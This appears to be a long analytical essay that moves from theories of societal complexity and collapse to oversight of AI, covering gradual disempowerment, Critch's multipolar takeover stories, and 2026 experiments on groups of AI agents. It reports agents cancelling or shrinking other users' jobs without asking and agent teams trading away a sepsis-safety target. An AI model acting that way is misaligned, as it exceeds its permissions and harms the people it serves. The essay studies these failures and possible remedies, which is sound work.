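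In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies become more complex to solve problems, for instance by letting people specialise so that they can feed a growing population. The first steps bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less, until the society has little to spare when a drought or an invasion arrives. When Rome ran out of profitable conquests, it taxed its own citizens more heavily and debased its currency to pay for the army. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* sums up the theory as collapse in response to "declining marginal returns on investment in complexity".

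Adding complexity can still be worthwhile when its returns are declining. Suppose a port's first ten inspectors find 80 dangerous cargoes a year, and ten more find another 15. The second group finds far fewer for the same wages, but hiring them is a mistake only if they cost more than the extra safety is worth. An article on the website Resilience treats climate change, pollution and soil loss as objective evidence that humanity has passed the midpoint of Tainter's curve. These harms are serious, but they don't show whether adding more complexity would do more good than harm.

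Melia calls Tainter's process "peak complexity", a term Tainter never used, and adds "proliferating unintended consequences" to the definition. He also connects it to everyday annoyances. His electricity supplier needed three attempts to install a smart meter that would heat his house, and according to official figures, 2.7 million such meters were not working properly. A ferry company rang to ask where he was while he was sitting on its ferry. The staff he dealt with couldn't understand or control their own systems, and he uses Maughan's writing on supply chains to explain why.

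Tainter's theory doesn't depend on ignorance, since an empire could understand its tax system perfectly and still go broke. Combining the theory with ignorance is still plausible, because staff who don't know how a system works tend to fix it with workarounds, which cause further problems. Melia admits that evidence about everyday breakdowns is sparse and that he had to rely on his own experience. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that poor customer service may be more profitable than good service. A customer on the phone can't easily tell whether a company has cut its helpdesk or become too complex to manage.

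### Whether the remedies are any good

Melia complains that the works he draws on are better at analysing problems than at solving them. The Intercept's reviewer makes the same complaint about Bridle, more angrily. The reviewer argues that the internet consists of cables and data centres that governments and companies paid for, expecting a return, and that nobody can take away their power by thinking about it differently. The reviewer would rather see the public take over the infrastructure, or even destroy it, but offers no plan for what would follow.

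Bridle's lack of a programme is partly deliberate. They told Google Design that they were trying not to "solutionize", and that people should ask whether they are trying to fix a problem or to help. This is sensible advice for an overconfident engineer, but not much use to a regulator who has to respond to a crash that afternoon. Bridle's TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018) is more practical, and suggests treating technology as a guide to what the problems are. The videos were quite clear evidence of a problem with advertising. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle a case brought by US regulators over children's data, and YouTube then stopped showing personalised advertisements on children's videos. The regulators were concerned with privacy rather than the content of the videos, but the change still made such videos less profitable to mass-produce,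 without anyone having to find out who had made each one.

Auerbach has in mind blunt measures like that one and the five-second pause that steadied the market in 2010. His remedy has the best record of the group, but people who made good children's programmes also lost income.

Melia suggests taking things away. He cites experiments by Leidy Klotz in which most participants tried to solve a problem by adding something, even when removing something would have worked better. In online security, for example, companies demanded so many complicated passwords that people needed another product to remember them. Melia acknowledges that competition pushes companies to keep adding, so one that simplifies alone may lose out. A rule for everyone avoids this problem. The ban on stub quotes, for example, removed a hazard from the whole US stock market at once. Bridle's warning that something gets hidden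 "every time something is simplified" doesn't apply to this kind of removal, because Bridle is thinking of ride-hailing apps, where a single button conceals the drivers, their pay and the law but leaves everything behind it as complicated as before.

Arbesman's method of patiently collecting faults suits engineers, and the regulators' five-month inquiry into the Flash Crash was a large example of it. But the method only works after something goes wrong, and it doesn't address who profits in the meantime. Organising, which Maughan and Bridle both come to favour, does address that, but it leaves open exactly what people should demand, and Auerbach's measures would give them something specific. The companies that could slow their networks down immediately mostly make money from speed, so they have little reason to do it until someone makes them.

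## What the argument means for oversight of automated systems and AI

Maughan advises organisations on AI, but he doesn't appear to have taken a position on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to Maughan's website, his consultancy uses fiction to help clients such as the World Health Organization and Volkswagen think critically about climate change, AI and augmented reality. HOLO lists AI, gene editing and self-driving cars among the news topics about which he asks what could go wrong. He also wants to challenge "Silicon Valley optimism", which he thinks uses the imagery of science fiction to sell products but leaves out the critical reflection. This criticism concerns the people who sell AI, so it doesn't show whether he thinks anyone can control the systems. AI safety researchers have made similar arguments, but he doesn't draw the comparison.

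### Two kinds of opacity

AI can be opaque at two levels. Model-level opacity means that nobody, including its developers, can follow the internal workings of a single AI model. System-level opacity means that nobody can follow the interactions among many separate systems, even if someone understands each one. Maughan's argument is about system-level opacity, which better tools for looking inside a model wouldn't necessarily reduce.

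Suppose nine delivery firms share two loading docks, and each dock can unload four lorries a night. Each firm has a one-line program that reads a number from 1 to 9. It sends the firm's lorry to dock A if the number is 4 or less, and to dock B otherwise. When the firms all receive different numbers, four lorries go to A and five go to B, so eight of them unload. When they all receive the same number, all nine lorries go to one dock and only four unload. Over nine nights in which each firm receives every number once, each program chooses A four times and B five times under both arrangements. An inspector who had one firm's code and a full record of its choices couldn't tell the good arrangement from the bad one. The fault is obvious here because we can see all nine programs, but rival firms would probably keep their records to themselves.

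AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, can fail in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services, and at most eight agents in each group could succeed. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers. The researchers used the same collection of numbers and prompts in both conditions and changed only the grouping. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results were very different.

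*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar failure with traffic. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. The researchers attribute this to agents on the same model having similar decision rules, so that a forecast about other drivers pushes them all in the same direction. People react to a warning in more varied ways, which may have spread them across the roads, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

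These failures are also hard for a supervisor to notice. When all the agents make the same mistake, they confidently agree and none reports a problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that this can look just like a system that is working properly.

### Why people might lose control

As other writers report his argument, Maughan describes a loss of control but says little about how it happens. The closest thing to an explanation is in the notes to his interview with Tech Won't Save Us, according to which he explains why predicting trends "isn't hard when you understand capitalism". This suggests he thinks incentives determine where these systems go.

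The philosopher Adam Bales raises a worry very close to Maughan's in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He says that AI could disempower people by making the world so complex that they struggle to understand it and to shape what happens. But he mentions this only in passing, and his paper is about AI systems that actively seize power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Businesses need people to supply goods and to buy them with what they earn. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments need people less and have less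 reason to look after them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little to lose by ignoring its citizens. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

On this account, people could lose control even of a system they understood perfectly, because it would no longer depend on them. This would also weaken the political organising that Maughan favours. Dockworkers, for example, couldn't close a port that ran without them. But Kulveit and colleagues are less gloomy than Maughan about the present. They think people have handed over only a small share of economic decisions to software for trading, logistics and recommendations, and that individual people still guide most of the economy. If they are right, the loss of control Maughan describes is still mostly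 in the future.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, disputes the idea that everyone would lose power. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. The likely result is that a few people hold most of the power, unless the AI is misaligned, which is the more familiar danger. The notes include a guess that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. They add that people have time to respond to a gradual problem.

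One answer is that ownership is only worth something while a state enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. But Parliament had to fight a civil war against one king before the monarchy lost that power, so the history supports the claim that nominal power can become empty, not the claim that nobody would notice. The objection still seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power. Whether software or a few billionaires are in charge may not matter much to a factory worker in Shenzhen, but it matters for oversight, because a government can tax, sue or regulate billionaires.

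The mathematician Andrew Critch, who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital, had published a related argument in March 2021. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies that need not intend any harm automate their management as well as their factories. They trade more and more with one another and eventually form a "production web" that can keep running without anything from outside companies.

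Critch's explanation is that some processes, such as wars and economies, are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". In the production web, the process is competition. If one company's managers see where things are heading and slow down, a rival takes their customers and the web continues. An insider could therefore understand the whole system and still be unable to change it alone. Maughan's emphasis on complexity tends to obscure this possibility.

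A reader who replied under the post pointed out that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and asked when such a company would ever use its resources against their interests. This is a good question, since shareholders need breathable air too. But each company may cause only a tiny part of the damage, and most of the harm may fall on people who own no shares. The refineries near Baotou could serve their owners faithfully and still fill a lake with acid. Governments have long experience with this kind of pollution, so Critch's story is frightening mainly if they can't regulate companies that move much faster than they do.

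### Experiments with groups of agents

Kulveit and Critch both describe futures that nobody can test yet, but researchers can test whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that they often don't.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In each team, a project-manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder agent. One job was to write software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It was impossible to do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28,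 the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would still have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

The teams gave up much more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was around 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and about 5 points or less for the other two models. But when the task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave, and a team's good result on one task may not carry over to another.

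The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the job, as instructed. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did notice. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

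This adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control those three behaviours directly. They also relied on a Claude model to decide from the transcripts whether the behaviours had happened. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments with remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the team and observed the result.

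Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the safety gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also didn't work on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change anybody's code. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

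The teams resemble the SAP planners, each of whom can point to somebody else's plan. But a single agent running the same model could usually find the problem, so the teams missed it because nobody had the job of looking, not because the system was too complex to understand. This is encouraging for a company that runs its own team of agents, because it can appoint a safety lead, but less so for a market or a supply chain, where nobody is in a position to appoint one.

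*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to that situation, because each of its agents works for a different person. In 77 scenarios, the users' requests competed for something they shared. The researchers compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with teams of separate agents that could communicate with each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models.

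| What the users share | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all their jobs | 30% of the best achievable value | 64% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% of the best achievable value | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the figure to 95.3% |
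| A group food order or trip | Kept one user's special request about half as often as the coordinator | About twice as often | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The causes varied. In the groups that shared a computing budget, many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank others' jobs without asking. The groups where this happened usually scored higher overall, so a regulator who looked only at the total score would have missed the problem.

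At the clinic, agents often had the knowledge they needed. In some scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, but no agent booked the patient in time. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message one another. The group orders fit Maughan's argument better. Other agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message reached it.

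The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the coordinator sees every request, which rival firms would never agree to. Paliskara and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody may be able to appoint a team lead in systems that "arise on their own".

### What an audit of one developer can show

Some governments are starting to require outside checks on AI companies. Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced general models) to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026.

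An auditor with good access can check whether a company follows its own safety rules and whether its tests are any good. This helps against secrecy, and Kroll would probably approve, since it makes a company vouch for what it sells. An auditor could also learn a surprising amount about group failures. Because many agents run on a few models, the auditor of a single developer can put hundreds of copies of its model together and see what they do. The sepsis experiment, for example, used only one company's models, so an auditor of that company could repeat it. Auditing one trading firm could not have revealed as much about the Flash Crash, because each firm had its own program.

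Still, all nine delivery firms would pass an audit, because each program does what its owner wants. One developer's auditor can't access another developer's agents, so it can't fully test how the two companies' agents would react to each other. Much of what went wrong in the 2026 experiments was also outside the model. Whoever sets up a team decides whether it has a safety lead, and the owner of an ordering platform decides whether agents can check out while they have unread messages. Neither has to be the developer. An annual audit can also miss later changes, since users can rearrange their agents in an afternoon.

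Australia's industry department funded *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which follows up an earlier report on "governed" systems of agents, where one organisation controls how the agents are set up. Governed systems are easier to oversee because that organisation can change the whole arrangement.

### Governing the interactions

Sommerville and colleagues recommend protocols for coalitions of systems. The experiments with AI agents suggest some specific protocols of this kind, and a few of these don't require anyone to understand the models.

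One remedy is to make the agents less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, giving the agents in a group different numbers reduced the waste, much as it would at the loading docks. The benefit is limited because agents that choose independently will sometimes crowd together by chance. Even with the best possible odds, nine such agents would average 7.40 successes out of a possible eight.

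Another option is to put a check at the point where a mistake becomes final. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders, Opus 5 teams kept the special request 45.5 percent of the time with nothing changed, and 73.1 percent of the time when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The check gives slow information time to arrive, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010.

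Regulators could also ask for tests of whole populations of agents, as the traffic researchers recommend. They want such tests to report costs separately for each type of participant, because an average can hide who pays. In their mixed groups, people and agents together did better than agents alone, but when most of the drivers were agents, the agents had higher costs than the people. The testers need some independence too. Gradient Institute warns that companies often use one language model to judge another, and two similar models may miss the same fault. (Both of the 2026 studies of teams used Claude models to judge the behaviour of Claude models, and Paliskara and colleagues say they did not check those judgments against human ones.)

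Writing any single remedy into law would be a mistake. A lead agent helped a great deal with the computing budget, but when only the lead could check out a group order, Opus 5 teams kept the request 47.4 percent of the time, hardly better than with no change. Requiring operators to test their whole arrangement and fix what they find would probably work better than requiring a lead. Such a rule would cover platforms and companies that run teams of agents, which an audit of a developer may not. It would be weakest where agents meet across many platforms and countries, for the same reason nobody has been able to impose digital documents on the shipping industry.

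These measures do little about gradual disempowerment, because even a perfectly coordinated automated economy might have no use for people. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have already lost and to study how whole societies of humans and AI systems behave. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.
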